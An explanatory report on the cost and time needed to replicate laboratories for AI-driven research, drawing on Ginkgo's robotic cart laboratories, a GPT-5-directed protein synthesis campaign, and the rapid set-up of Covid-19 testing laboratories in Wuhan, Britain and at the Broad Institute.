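# How fast laboratories and pilot plants can be copied, and what it costs

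## What has to be in place before a new facility can run experiments

A pilot plant is a small working version of an industrial process, which engineers build to learn how the process behaves before they commit to full-scale production. The world has a limited number of laboratories and pilot plants, and each can run only so many experiments a month. Researchers' time has so far been about as scarce, because people had to think up the experiments, write the protocols and analyse the results. AI could make facilities the scarcer of the two. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026), a proposal for software to run automated laboratories, compares a human scientist, who might suggest a handful of follow-up experiments a week, with an AI agent that can produce hundreds of plausible variants an hour.

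Suppose AI systems could propose a thousand times more worthwhile experiments than today's laboratories can run. Could money buy enough laboratories to run them, and how soon would those laboratories produce reliable results? Few people have worked on such questions. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI might become but hardly at all about how long it would take to develop any particular technology using AI. It identifies only one public attempt that makes its assumptions about AI explicit, a study of how fast solar power could grow with abundant robot labour.

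How long a new facility takes to open matters most for takeoff, the period in which AI systems would go from roughly human-level to far beyond it, partly by speeding up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that if current trends continue until AI systems contribute as much research effort as people do, AI research effort would then grow at least 25-fold a year. The amount of AI work the same hardware can do would grow about tenfold a year, and the stock of hardware about 2.5-fold. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes a little over two years. The extrapolation may well be too fast, but even at fivefold a year the same increase takes a little over four. A laboratory that opens three years after the decision to build it would miss most or all of such a period. Time therefore matters more than cost here, because a determined government or company can usually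 find more money.

Some research needs no new laboratory. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026, Los Alamos National Laboratory) describes fields in which a computer can hold the problem and the candidate answers and run the decisive test. One example is a public table of the largest known graphs (networks of points and links) for 126 combinations of two properties. Its log lists 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, spread over 80 of the 126 entries. The burst coincides with the arrival of AI-assisted systems, though DeBardeleben cautions that this does not establish the cause. Much AI research works the same way, since its experiments are training runs and tests that software can launch and score. It depends on physical factories only for the additional chips it needs.

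Research on medicines, materials, batteries and chips needs equipment. DeBardeleben partly accepts the objection that capable AI should also make it cheaper to choose experiments and check their results, but reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made.

### What a facility costs

A laboratory's cost has five parts: the building, the equipment, integration (installing the machines and making them work together), staff, and consumables (the reagents, plastics and gases that experiments use up). The first three are capital costs, which the owner pays once. Staff and consumables cost money for as long as the laboratory runs.

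Building prices are the easiest to find. The *Life Science Fit-Out Accommodation Guide* from Scottish Enterprise, Scotland's economic development agency, gives early-2026 prices for converting an empty shell into a working laboratory. The prices depend on the containment level, the UK's version of the biosafety level, which sets the precautions for handling organisms on a scale of 1 to 4. Level 2 is for organisms that cause disease but are unlikely to spread if staff follow procedure, and level 3 is for those that cause severe disease. For a project of up to 1,000 square metres, a level 2 laboratory costs £3,360 to £5,040 per square metre and a level 3 laboratory costs £6,400 to £9,600. The middle estimate for level 2 falls from £4,200 per square metre at that size to £2,250 for projects of up to 10,000 square metres. American prices are higher. *Life Sciences Fit Out Cost Guide* (Ungles,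 D'Orlando and colleagues, 2025) puts the average across six US markets at $741 per square foot, or about $8,000 per square metre.

A mid-priced level 2 laboratory of 1,000 square metres costs about £4.2 million to fit out, excluding laboratory equipment. Scottish Enterprise advises a reserve of 10–20% for unexpected technical problems and warns that running costs often exceed what young companies expect. Integration, which means connecting instruments so they can pass samples and data to one another, has no price per square metre because its cost depends on which instruments are connected. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) lists integration among the main obstacles to self-driving laboratories, in which robots run the experiments and software chooses the next ones. According to the paper,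 fixed set-up costs can also cancel much of the benefit of automation for small projects.

A thousand copies of the £4.2 million laboratory would cost £4.2 billion to fit out. Instruments and staff would make the total several times larger, but a large state or company could still afford it. Getting all thousand ready at the same time would be harder than paying for them.

### From the decision to the first valid result

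The owner first finds a site and obtains permits, which cover the building work, fire safety and the organisms or chemicals in use. Many buildings are unsuitable. Scottish Enterprise gives 4.2 to 4.5 metres as the typical floor-to-floor height for level 2 work, and sensitive instruments need a floor that hardly vibrates. Designers then draw up a layout for the planned experiments, with power, drainage and ventilation. Buyers order the equipment, builders construct the rooms, and technicians install the machines.

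Commissioning and qualification come next. Staff show that the installed equipment works, and then that it meets its specification. In an ordinary laboratory this means testing the ventilation, fume cupboards and gas lines, validating the instruments, training people and writing down the procedures. Researchers can then move in, calibrate the instruments and start experiments. A sensible first experiment is often one whose answer is already known, because a wrong answer then points to a fault in the laboratory.

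Lead time is the time between ordering something (a machine, a building, a permit) and being able to use it, and for some ordinary building equipment it is now close to or more than two years. *Supply chain* (2026), by the construction consultancy Linesight, gives about 100 to 105 weeks for large generators in the Americas, up from 60 to 70 weeks in 2024. Electrical switchgear mostly takes 30 to 40 weeks, and cooling and air-handling plant roughly 26 to 40. *Navigating Continued Challenges for Life Sciences Projects* (D'Orlando, 2023) shows that laboratory builders need the same kinds of equipment. In June 2023 their generators took 72 to 95 weeks and their air handlers 40 to 75.

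Linesight traces the generator shortage to demand from AI data centres. The data centres that might run the AI scientists are therefore already lengthening the wait for equipment the scientists' laboratories would need. A small laboratory in a well-served building can do without a large generator of its own, but a thousand new laboratories might not all find such buildings, and their orders would lengthen the wait further.

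### Why a doubled budget can leave the finish date almost unchanged

Some steps can overlap and others cannot. *Ten Best Practices*, from the US Government Accountability Office, defines the critical path as the longest path through the sequence of activities. This chain of dependent steps sets the project's shortest possible duration. Every step off that path has some float, the time it can slip before the finish date moves.

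A hypothetical laboratory has a chosen site and a supplier for its ventilation and electrical equipment, but the supplier has a 16-month backlog. The owner doubles the budget, hires specialists to prepare the permit applications, and adds a second shift of builders and a second team of installers.

| Step | Can start after | Months, original budget | Months, doubled budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | decision to build | 3 | 3 |
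| Permits | design | 4 | 3 |
| Construction | permits | 8 | 5 |
| Delivery of ventilation and electrical plant | design | 16 | 16 |
| Installation | construction and delivery | 2 | 1 |
| Qualification | installation | 3 | 3 |
| First valid result | qualification | 1 | 1 |
| **Finish** | | **month 25** | **month 24** |

The extra money takes a total of five months off three steps but shortens the project by only one month. On the original budget, the builders finish in month 15 and the plant arrives in month 19, so construction has four months of float. Speeding up construction just leaves the finished rooms empty for eight months instead of four. The month saved comes from installation, the only accelerated step on the critical path.

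Now suppose the owner finds a supplier who can deliver in nine months. On the original budget the project finishes in month 21, because construction has become the limit. Doubling the budget to pay for a second shift of builders is now worthwhile, because it brings the finish forward to month 17. Whether the extra spending helps depends on what else is holding up the work.

Project managers have two standard ways to shorten a critical path, and GAO's *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration* lists the side effects of each. "Crashing" adds people or machines to a step, which raises the cost and can lower the quality when the new workers have less experience. "Fast tracking" overlaps steps that would ideally be done in sequence, which adds risk. D'Orlando recommends a version of fast tracking for laboratories, ordering the items that take longest to arrive before the design is complete. In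 the invented case, this could save up to three months, at the risk of getting ventilation of the wrong size.

### Experiments per month and months per answer

A facility's usable capacity is how many experiments with reliable results it can run each month. This is lower than the rated capacity in its specification. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* notes that in shared robotic laboratories, experiments often queue for an instrument, and related experiments repeat set-up steps they could have shared. Suppose a robot is rated at 1,000 experiments a month. If it is out of service a fifth of the time, spends a quarter of the remaining time on calibration and control samples, and a tenth of the remaining results fail when someone repeats the experiment, its usable capacity is 540 experiments a month.

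More facilities raise the number of experiments that can run at once, but they don't shorten cycle time, which is how long one experiment takes from start to result. If a cell culture takes two weeks to grow, a hundred laboratories can produce a hundred times as many cultures as one, but the first results still arrive two weeks after the start. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, is generally optimistic about AI in biology in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but he concedes that culturing cells can take days or weeks with no obvious way to speed it up, and that animal experiments can take months or more.

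Reported speed-ups often blur this distinction. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times faster than a chemist who needs half a day for each. The system handled 16 samples at once. If it ran full batches around the clock, each batch took about four and a half hours, close to the chemist's half-day, so nearly all of the gain came from running experiments in parallel and overnight.

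Serial depth is the number of experimental rounds that must run in sequence because each depends on the last. Suppose a biologist treats cells, sees which survive, and uses the result to choose the next treatment. If she needs five rounds and each culture takes two weeks, the work takes ten weeks. Another hundred laboratories would let her test more treatments in each round, but she would still have to wait for one round before planning the next. A field with many independent questions gains much more from extra laboratories, because separate teams can work on the questions at the same time. Amodei thinks that many, perhaps most, of biology's major discoveries are independent in this way.

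Better thinking might loosen both limits. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book on the dangers of AI, argues that a very capable reasoner would often find the answer in existing data, devise a faster test, combine several tests, or prepare for its ten best guesses at once and skip the test. All of these are possible, and together they could greatly reduce the number of rounds a project needs. But they work by changing the experiments, and a planner cannot count on them for any particular project. One of the page's historical examples, the Human Genome Project, also depended on hardware. It finished two years early because improved methods and equipment did most of the mapping in the last two years, and someone had to build, deliver and install that equipment first.

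### Three ways to add capacity

The quickest way to run more experiments is to use existing equipment for more hours, since the rooms, permits and machines are already there. A week has 168 hours, so an instrument that now works a 40-hour week can do at most 4.2 times as much. *Infrastructure First* (2026), which argues for robotic laboratories in poorer countries, describes how human working hours limit the use of equipment. For example, a chemist making organic compounds by hand rarely exceeds about ten reactions a day. Longer hours cannot supply a thousandfold increase, though they might supply the first few-fold increase while construction goes on elsewhere.

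Converting an existing building (retrofit) avoids the new shell needed for construction on an empty site (greenfield). This makes offices much cheaper, but it may save little or nothing on laboratories. THECB (2026), the coordinating board for public higher education in Texas, gives $302 per square foot for renovating general offices and $666 for building new ones. For general laboratories, it gives $883 for renovation and $854 for new construction. Each figure is an average plus one standard deviation, so a wide spread among renovation projects could inflate the renovation figures, but the contrast with offices suggests that most of a laboratory's cost is in its services rather than its shell. Conversion may still save time if building a shell would have delayed the opening, but it helps little if the project is waiting for ventilation equipment or qualification.

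Building new is the slowest of the three options and the only one without an obvious limit. There are records of how long it has taken for projects ranging from Covid-19 testing laboratories to the Manhattan Project's uranium and plutonium plants. Such different projects can be compared on four facts: what the facility cost, how long it took from the decision to build until the first valid result, which step set the schedule, and what extra money did or did not shorten. The opening date is a poor substitute for the date of the first valid result, because a facility can open months before anyone has reason to trust its results.

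## Robotic laboratories for biology, chemistry and materials

Robots have worked in laboratories since the 1980s, yet people still do most experiments by hand. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* attributes this to the robots' design. The usual robotic line repeats one procedure very fast, but engineers may have to rebuild it for a new test, a different plate or an extra preparation step, so many lines are underused. Ginkgo, a Boston biotechnology company, has an interest in this argument because it sells a more flexible alternative, but materials researchers in a survey it cites had similar worries about integrating equipment and maintaining custom systems.

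Fixed lines can repeat one kind of test in very large numbers. Recursion, a drug-discovery company in Salt Lake City, uses robots in a former sporting-goods shop to repeatedly treat and photograph cells. It can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Laboratories like this could run millions of variations on one test for AI systems. But AI systems working across all of biology would need thousands of different tests, and engineers would have to adapt the machines to each one.

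### How a laboratory made of carts runs an experiment

Ginkgo builds its laboratories from modules called Reconfigurable Automation Carts. A cart usually carries one instrument, such as an incubator or a liquid dispenser, together with a robot arm and a section of magnetic track. The carts stand side by side so that their tracks join up. Samples travel along the track in plastic plates, typically with 384 small wells, each holding its own reaction. When a plate reaches the right cart, the arm moves it from the track into the instrument and later puts it back.

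Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the steps of an experiment that makes a protein in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. One dispenser puts a buffer solution into every well. Another uses sound to add tiny droplets of the ingredients that vary between wells. A third machine adds DNA carrying the instructions for the protein, and the first dispenser then adds an extract of broken-up bacteria. A plate reader checks that the ingredients are in the wells. The plate spends about 20 hours in an incubator at 30°C, and another reader then measures how much protein formed.

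Many experiments share the carts at once. When a scientist submits a job, the scheduling software looks for a time slot in which each instrument will be free when the job needs it. On its August earnings call, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) said it typically runs about 30 different protocols a day, or more than 100 runs including repeats.

### Fifty more carts in three weeks

Nebula, Ginkgo's own laboratory in Boston, has 105 carts. In May 2026 it had just over 50 devices and planned to have 103 to 105 carts, according to Index.vn's *Ginkgo Bioworks Q1 2026 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). In August Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, told investors that staff had added 50 carts and were running experiments on the enlarged system about three weeks later. They put the carts in place, connected them and fixed software that broke at the larger size.

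A Ginkgo engineer told R&D World that one cart can join a workflow in "about ten minutes". At that speed, adding fifty carts one after another would take about eight hours, so getting the whole system to work together presumably took most of the three weeks.

Three weeks is very fast for 50 instruments, but it leaves out most of the time between the decision to expand and the first result. Ginkgo had already built the carts, and the room and staff were in place. It may also have owned many of the instruments and moved them from its old benches onto the new carts. In March Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) announced that it would move all its research services onto Nebula and retire its traditional benches. In its August accounts Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) reported spending only $4.6 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, while 50 carts would cost more than $16 million at the prices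 it charges the US government. Reusing instruments could explain some of this gap, though some of the spending could also fall in earlier periods or under other headings.

### Two orders from a national laboratory

The best public price data come from two systems that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory in Washington State, has ordered from Ginkgo. *Ginkgo Joins Genesis Project to Build a $47 Million Autonomous Robot Lab* (Soufi, 2025) describes both.

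The smaller system cost $4.6 million (Soufi also gives $4.7 million) and has 14 carts and 18 instruments. It occupies 1,800 square feet of an existing building, inside a sealed chamber for microbes that live without oxygen. The larger system will cost $47 million and have 97 carts and more than 100 instruments in a planned 32,000 square feet. Soufi reported in December 2025 that the Department of Energy expected to break ground in 2026 and open the facility by 2030. Ginkgo had begun work on it by August 2026. The Energy Secretary opened the smaller system in December 2025, though Scientific American mistakenly describes it as the $47 million one.

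These figures give a rough price per cart, including its instrument:

| System | Price | Carts | Price per cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, opened December 2025 | $4.6 million | 14 | about $330,000 |
| Larger, due by 2030 | $47 million | 97 | about $485,000 |

Kelly counted 13 carts at the December opening, which would raise the first figure to about $350,000. Buying seven times as many carts did not lower the price per cart. Economies of scale could still exist, since the larger system may need more expensive instruments and its price may include more design work, but the comparison gives a planner little reason to assume a bulk discount.

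The building may cost extra. At the American average of $741 per square foot quoted earlier, fitting out 32,000 square feet would cost about $24 million. If the $47 million covers only Ginkgo's work, the complete laboratory would cost roughly $70 million.

The larger laboratory is due to open about four years after its announcement. Ginkgo installed 50 carts in three weeks in Boston, so two batches of that size would fill the new laboratory in a month or two. Most of the four years must go on other work, such as designing and constructing the space, buying specialised instruments and building the carts. Paying for faster installation would save a few weeks at most. Using a finished building might save years, if a suitable one were available.

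A thousand copies of the larger system would cost $47 billion before any building work. They would need 97,000 carts, about 800 times the combined number that Ginkgo now runs in Boston and has installed at the national laboratory. Ginkgo and its instrument suppliers would have to become mass manufacturers.

Laboratories with a narrower purpose can be much cheaper. The Innovative Genomics Institute, a genome-editing centre in California, has a $1 million robotic system that uses computer vision to pick out microbes from cattle guts. Scientific American reports that one automation engineer and one microbiologist run it. A thousand of these systems would cost $1 billion and need 1,000 automation engineers and 1,000 microbiologists. Hiring them may be harder than raising the money.

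### The protein campaign

The fullest public record of an AI system directing a robotic laboratory comes from Ginkgo and OpenAI. Smith and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to the carts in Boston and asked it to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method uses extract from broken-up cells to make a protein in a tube or well, so there are no cells to keep alive. Researchers use it to test protein designs quickly. The best recipe is hard to find because the ingredients interact in complicated ways.

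GPT-5 proposed recipes for making a protein whose green glow let a plate reader measure the yield. Each plate held four copies of 78 recipes, along with control reactions and samples of known concentration. A program checked whether the robots could carry out each design. The researchers asked for twice as many designs as they needed because some failed this check. Other software turned the approved designs into instructions for the carts and sent the results back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote a notebook entry and designed the next round.

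| Round | Plates | Different recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 worked without earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 received the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff added ingredients, many of them GPT-5's suggestions |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA and cell extract; GPT-5 gained internet access, analysis tools, fuller data and a paper describing the best published recipe |
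| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Similar approach to round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Researchers chose designs by scoring GPT-5's reasoning |

The six rounds used 480 plates. Smith and colleagues give a total of 29,527 recipes, but their figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. They report about 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates for the whole six-month project.

The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe. It produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre, 27% more than the published recipe's 2.39 grams.

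These gains are useful, but they are limited evidence of what the robots and GPT-5 can do. The headline figures come from tests that staff ran by hand in 2-millilitre tubes. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same recipe made only 0.29 grams per litre, probably because less oxygen reached the reaction. The benchmark figures come from the earlier paper, so any difference between the two laboratories' materials or technique would also affect the comparison.

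Most of the saving on ingredients also came from using less cell extract and DNA, which GPT-5 did not normally control because the robots' standard procedure added a fixed amount of each. The published recipe cost $1,676 per litre and the new one about $1,283, and only about $65 of that difference came from the chemical reagents. GPT-5 still had to find a mixture that made more protein with less of these expensive materials. But Ginkgo's staff had also improved the extract, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from their work and how much from the model's.

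The recipe may not work as well for other proteins. When the researchers tried one of the best recipes on 12 of them, six appeared clearly on a standard test and a more sensitive test detected nine. All the authors are current or former employees of Ginkgo or OpenAI, which paid for the work. NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* reports that the paper had not been peer reviewed. Ginkgo already sells the improved mixture.

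### What people still did

Smith and colleagues describe human work in the experiments as mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials. According to their list of contributions, eight people loaded and unloaded the carts or did the manual experiments, eight prepared batches of cell extract and six monitored the laboratory remotely. Others made the DNA, mixed stock solutions, and wrote the software and every protocol the robots followed.

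The robots also needed human help to become accurate. In the early plates of round 0, four copies of the same recipe could differ by more than 40%, which GPT-5 noted in its notebook. Staff diluted some solutions so that the dispenser could measure them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. Typical variation then fell to 17%.

GPT-5 made serious design errors on only two of the 480 plates. On one, it exceeded the permitted volume to fit in extra ingredients. On the other, a unit conversion mistake left every well with nothing but sugars. The error rate was low partly because the checking program kept GPT-5 within procedures that people had already made to work.

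### Why it took six months

The reactions took very little of the time. Six rounds of 20 hours add up to five days. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours, and six rounds of that length would take seven and a half days. Even with two more days per round for setup and analysis, all six would fit into about three weeks.

A shortage of instruments probably doesn't explain a longer schedule, since 480 plates over six months is fewer than three a day. The campaign shared the carts with other work, and Smith and colleagues mention that instrument availability affected which incubator they used. But the delays they describe amount to hours, and it would take a great many of them to add up to months.

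Preparation between rounds looks like the main limit. The first three rounds took about four months and the last three took two. During the slower part, staff were correcting the dispensing, buying the ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested and improving the DNA and cell extract. Some of that preparation time may have been spent waiting for deliveries, but Smith and colleagues give no dates that would separate waiting from work.

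A second identical laboratory would therefore have done little to shorten this project, though it could have run more plates in each round or worked on a different protein. To finish sooner, the team needed its materials and procedures to be ready earlier. At the pace of the last three rounds, all six rounds would have taken four months, and a team starting with good materials might finish even faster.

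More experiments didn't reliably bring more progress. The first round was the largest, with 146 plates, but the biggest improvement came in round 3, which used only 48. By then the staff had improved the materials and given GPT-5 better tools and the published recipe. These changes came together, so how much each one helped is unknown. Making them in the first month would probably have helped more than running a thousand times as many plates.

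### Teaching the robots a new experiment

According to Kelly, the supplier of a robotic line usually builds it, tests it with water and ships it. The customer then finds out whether it works with real cells and chemicals and, if it doesn't, has to find the fault. This stage can keep a laboratory from producing useful results long after its machines are running.

Ginkgo tries to do more of that work before a sale. If Nebula has the right instruments, a customer can run a protocol there before buying a system. Ginkgo's online service, launched in March 2026, lets scientists describe an experiment in ordinary language. An AI system called EstiMate checks whether the available instruments can run it and quotes a price.

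The approach seems to make some new experiments much quicker to start. Scientific American describes a demonstration in February 2026 at which conference visitors suggested experiments earlier in the day and found dozens running when they arrived that afternoon. But software can only use the instruments that are present, and a protocol that runs does not always give accurate results. The protein campaign used standard instruments and a well-known method but still needed new solutions before its measurements were consistent.

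Other laboratories have had similar problems with ordinary machines. At the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, researchers had to fit a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. The A-Lab can now run experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American. But when a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops, and a graduate student gets a message in the night and may be able to fix the fault remotely.

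In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. If checking takes as long as it did before, a faster laboratory just builds up a longer backlog of unverified results, and copying it would add to that backlog.

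### Who is buying the capacity

A robotic laboratory can do more work in the same space. Kelly told investors that Nebula fits the same equipment into about a third of the space of a manual laboratory. Combined with the roughly fourfold gain from running day and night, that implies up to 12 times as many instrument-hours per square foot. The gain depends on having enough experiments to keep the instruments running overnight.

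Ginkgo's accounts don't suggest that customers have been waiting for laboratory capacity. Its revenue fell from $227 million in 2024 to $170 million in 2025, according to R&D World, and a restructuring that began in 2024 cut its workforce by more than half. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $20 million, 48% lower than a year earlier. Ginkgo attributes most of that fall to ending programmes as part of the restructuring, so the fall is weak evidence about demand for the robots. Revenue rose to $28 million in the third quarter.

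Ginkgo also has far more space than it needs. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent $14 million on leased space that it did not occupy, after subtracting income from subletting. At that rate, the empty space costs $56 million a year, more than the $47 million robotic laboratory. Some of it may be unsuitable for laboratory work, but a lack of rooms does not limit expansion, at least at Ginkgo.

Much of the recent demand comes from governments. The Department of Energy is paying for the two systems in Washington State. Caltech, Northwestern and the University of Maryland are getting Ginkgo laboratories through a National Science Foundation programme worth about $400 million, and Massachusetts is funding one at MIT through a state grant. In November Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) announced its first sale of a robotic laboratory to a large drug company, Novo. Public buyers may value the technology for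 reasons other than immediate use, so their orders are weaker evidence of a shortage than orders from drug companies.

The online service is growing from a small base. Scientific American reported in its July 2026 issue that the service received a handful of inquiries a day. In the third quarter, 22 customers signed up for Ginkgo's tests of how the body absorbs and breaks down drugs, and 20 were new to the company. Ginkgo is also giving free time on Nebula to research teams in a National Science Foundation programme. That may be good marketing, but it also suggests that the laboratory has spare time.

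Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of the AI company Lila Sciences, argues that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize were limited by intelligence and that running more experiments would mostly bring small improvements. If so, demand might be modest. Lila sells AI for scientific reasoning, so the argument suits its business. Even if he is right about the past, better AI may increase demand for experiments, and OpenAI has already begun using Ginkgo's service to generate data.

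## Covid-19 testing laboratories and the supply of instruments

Early in 2020 several governments wanted many copies of one laboratory within weeks, each running only the PCR test for Covid-19, as many times a day as possible. Technicians receive a swab in a tube of liquid, take out a small amount of the liquid and add chemicals that break open the virus. A machine extracts the genetic material, and a robot mixes it with the test's ingredients in a plastic plate with 96 wells. A PCR machine then repeatedly doubles any viral genetic material until there is enough to detect. Each step needs its own machines and supplies, so a shortage at any one step can hold up the rest.

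### Three laboratories in three weeks or less

The quickest laboratory to set up was Huo-Yan ("fire eye") in Wuhan, run by the Chinese genomics company BGI. According to BGI (2020), the district government provided a site on 29 January 2020, BGI finished the design on 30 January, and construction started the next day. A team of 279 people completed the main construction in five days, and the laboratory began trial operation on 5 February. *Wuhan lab for virus testing starts trial operations* (Deng, 2020) dates the official approval to 31 January. Counting from that date would shorten the project from seven days to five.

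Huo-Yan had 1,000 square metres of biosafety level 2 testing space, the same area as the £4.2 million laboratory priced earlier. Donors gave instruments, 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for construction and 2 million yuan for testing and related research, which presumably covered only part of the cost. BGI was also expanding a laboratory that was already producing results and kept producing them, according to *Effect of large-scale testing platform in prevention and control* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2020). Together the old and new rooms could run 14,000 tests a day by 9 February and more than 20,000 by 1 March.

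The British laboratories took about three weeks to set up. Christopher Molloy, who runs Medicines Discovery Catapult, a publicly funded centre for drug research, described the work to the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic (Molloy (2025), in *Draft Witness Statement of Professor Christopher Molloy*). He offered the centre's help on the morning of 19 March 2020, and later that day an Oxford professor working with the government asked him to set up a large testing laboratory in north-west England. Within 24 hours he and his colleagues had chosen an empty block of offices and laboratories at Alderley Park, a science park in Cheshire. Other teams converted sites in Milton Keynes and Glasgow, and the three became the first Lighthouse Laboratories.

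Setting up Alderley Park cost more than £1.5 million, excluding the test reagents. That figure is low partly because the three sites borrowed over 400 pieces of equipment from British research organisations. At Milton Keynes, universities supplied most of the roughly 100 PCR machines, according to Alan McNally, a microbiologist who helped to run the site (*Witness Statement of Prof Alan McNally*, 2025). The liquid-handling robots came from the Swiss company Tecan, and about 20 extraction machines came from the American company Thermo Fisher. Most of the staff were university researchers whose own laboratories had closed in the lockdown. *Collaboration during a crisis*, by Ulhuq and Berry, reports that the site invited volunteers to an induction day within 48 hours of a telephone interview, and that they worked their first 12-hour night shift the following evening.

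The Broad Institute, a genomics centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had the easiest task because it already had the rooms, robots, staff and the federal certificate that American laboratories need before doctors can use their results. It converted its clinical laboratory in two weeks in March 2020, according to VOA Learning English. The team's main job was to adapt the test to run on the institute's own liquid-handling machines (Harvard Gazette, 2020). The radio station WBUR, quoted by Lexvivo (2020), reported that the laboratory ran 100 samples from the state health department on 23 March and started on patients' samples the next day. In the first days it could run about 2,000 tests a day (Broad Institute, 2020).

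| | Huo-Yan, Wuhan | Lighthouse Laboratory, Milton Keynes | Broad Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to first patient tests | 5 to 7 days | 2 to 3 weeks | about 2 weeks |
| Tests a day soon after opening | 14,000 (capacity) | 600 (tests run) | 2,000 (capacity) |
| A later daily figure, not necessarily the peak | over 20,000 (capacity, 1 March 2020) | 30,000 (tests run, 3 May 2020) | 35,000 (capacity, later in the pandemic) |
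| Machines | partners, donors and BGI's sister company MGI | universities, Tecan and Thermo Fisher | its own |
| What probably set the opening date | building the rooms | gathering machines and training staff | adapting the test to the robots |

### What made the speed possible

The first three Lighthouse Laboratories used a test that Thermo Fisher already sold and American regulators had cleared, so none of them had to develop its own. Every site ran the same steps, so Cheshire and Glasgow could directly adopt a procedure that worked in Milton Keynes. Molloy had planned a similar factory-like laboratory, for testing chemicals, 15 years earlier at the drug company GSK.

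Officials also dropped or postponed the usual paperwork. Medicines Discovery Catapult paid for the Alderley Park laboratory from its own funds and signed its contract on 21 April, about a month after work started. The government repaid it on 27 April. By the end of October the Department of Health had signed 407 contracts for testing and tracing, worth £7 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The government's approach to test and trace in England* (2020). It awarded 121 of them, worth £5 billion, without competition under emergency rules. The report also describes problems with working this way, including poorly managed conflicts of interest and work that started before a contract was awarded.

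Changes to safety and quality rules also saved time. In early March, British officials let containment level 2 laboratories run the test, which had previously required the scarcer level 3 laboratories. McNally estimates this raised the potential capacity of public laboratories from about 1,000 tests a day to about 5,000 without any new construction. Until the Milton Keynes site opened, only accredited laboratories could run respiratory virus tests whose results doctors would act on. The Lighthouse Laboratories started testing without accreditation. Health service teams inspected them instead, and health service laboratories tested some of the same samples to see whether the results agreed.

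These shortcuts are available only when a delay would obviously do more harm than a mistake. They also did not shorten the time before the decision. McNally thinks the Lighthouse Laboratories opened too late to affect the first wave, and that the government could have planned them in January and February. Cases were falling by the time the Milton Keynes laboratory reached full output.

### From 600 tests a day to 30,000

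The Milton Keynes laboratory ran about 600 tests on 1 April, its first day with real samples, and 1,200 a day a week later. It ran 28,000 on 28 April and reached 30,000 on 3 May, so its first-day output was about 2% of what it could do a month later.

The PCR machines probably did not limit the laboratory's output. At 30,000 tests a day it filled a little over 300 plates, or about three for each machine, and a run usually takes an hour or two. Much of the delay came at the start of the process, where two people at a safety cabinet needed 45 minutes to prepare a batch. A robot could prepare 90 samples in 10 minutes, and McNally credits these robots with most of the increase. Automation also speeds up extraction. *High-throughput and automated screening for COVID-19* describes a comparison in which a machine of the kind BGI used in Wuhan extracted 192 samples in 68 minutes, while manual extraction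 of 24 samples took 110 minutes. The machine therefore extracted about 13 times as many samples a minute.

Robots accept only the tubes they were set up for. Milton Keynes sometimes received thousands of samples in a night from the testing company Randox in a different kind of vial, and staff had to process them by hand. Molloy lists such variation among the main constraints on the whole network. The choice of tube for the swab kits could therefore cancel much of the benefit of an expensive machine.

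Supply problems nearly stopped the laboratory in its first week. On 2 April managers realised that nobody on site knew how to keep it stocked for tens of thousands of tests a day. Even pipette tips are needed in large numbers, because a technician or robot uses a fresh one for each transfer to avoid carrying virus between samples. If one test takes five tips, 30,000 tests take 150,000. Soldiers from the Royal Army Logistics Corps arrived on 3 April, set up a warehouse and took over the stock. McNally believes that testing would have stopped without them.

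Staff numbers grew along with the machines. The Milton Keynes laboratory moved to 24-hour work on 28 April, when it had 240 trained people in four teams. At 30,000 tests a day, that is 125 tests for each person on the rota. Xie and colleagues report that Huo-Yan had a team of 130, which would be about 150 tests a day per person at full capacity.

Huo-Yan averaged far less than that. By 6 March it had completed about 163,000 tests, or at most 5,300 a day since it opened. EyeShenzhen (2020) reported only 110,000 on 5 March. According to Xie and colleagues, some hospitals would not send samples because they distrusted results from an outside laboratory. Most of the group worked for BGI and had a reason to blame the hospitals. Still, a laboratory with rooms, robots and staff in place can be half idle because too few samples arrive.

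### When money was no longer the limit

Britain ran short of testing capacity in autumn 2020 despite a very large budget. Demand jumped when schools and universities reopened, and laboratories ran at up to 93% of capacity in September. The National Audit Office attributes the shortage to late openings of new laboratories, difficulty in staffing them, late deliveries of equipment, and problems with the supply of swabs, test kits and reagents. The share of people tested in person in the community who had their result within 24 hours fell from 93% in June to 14% in mid-October.

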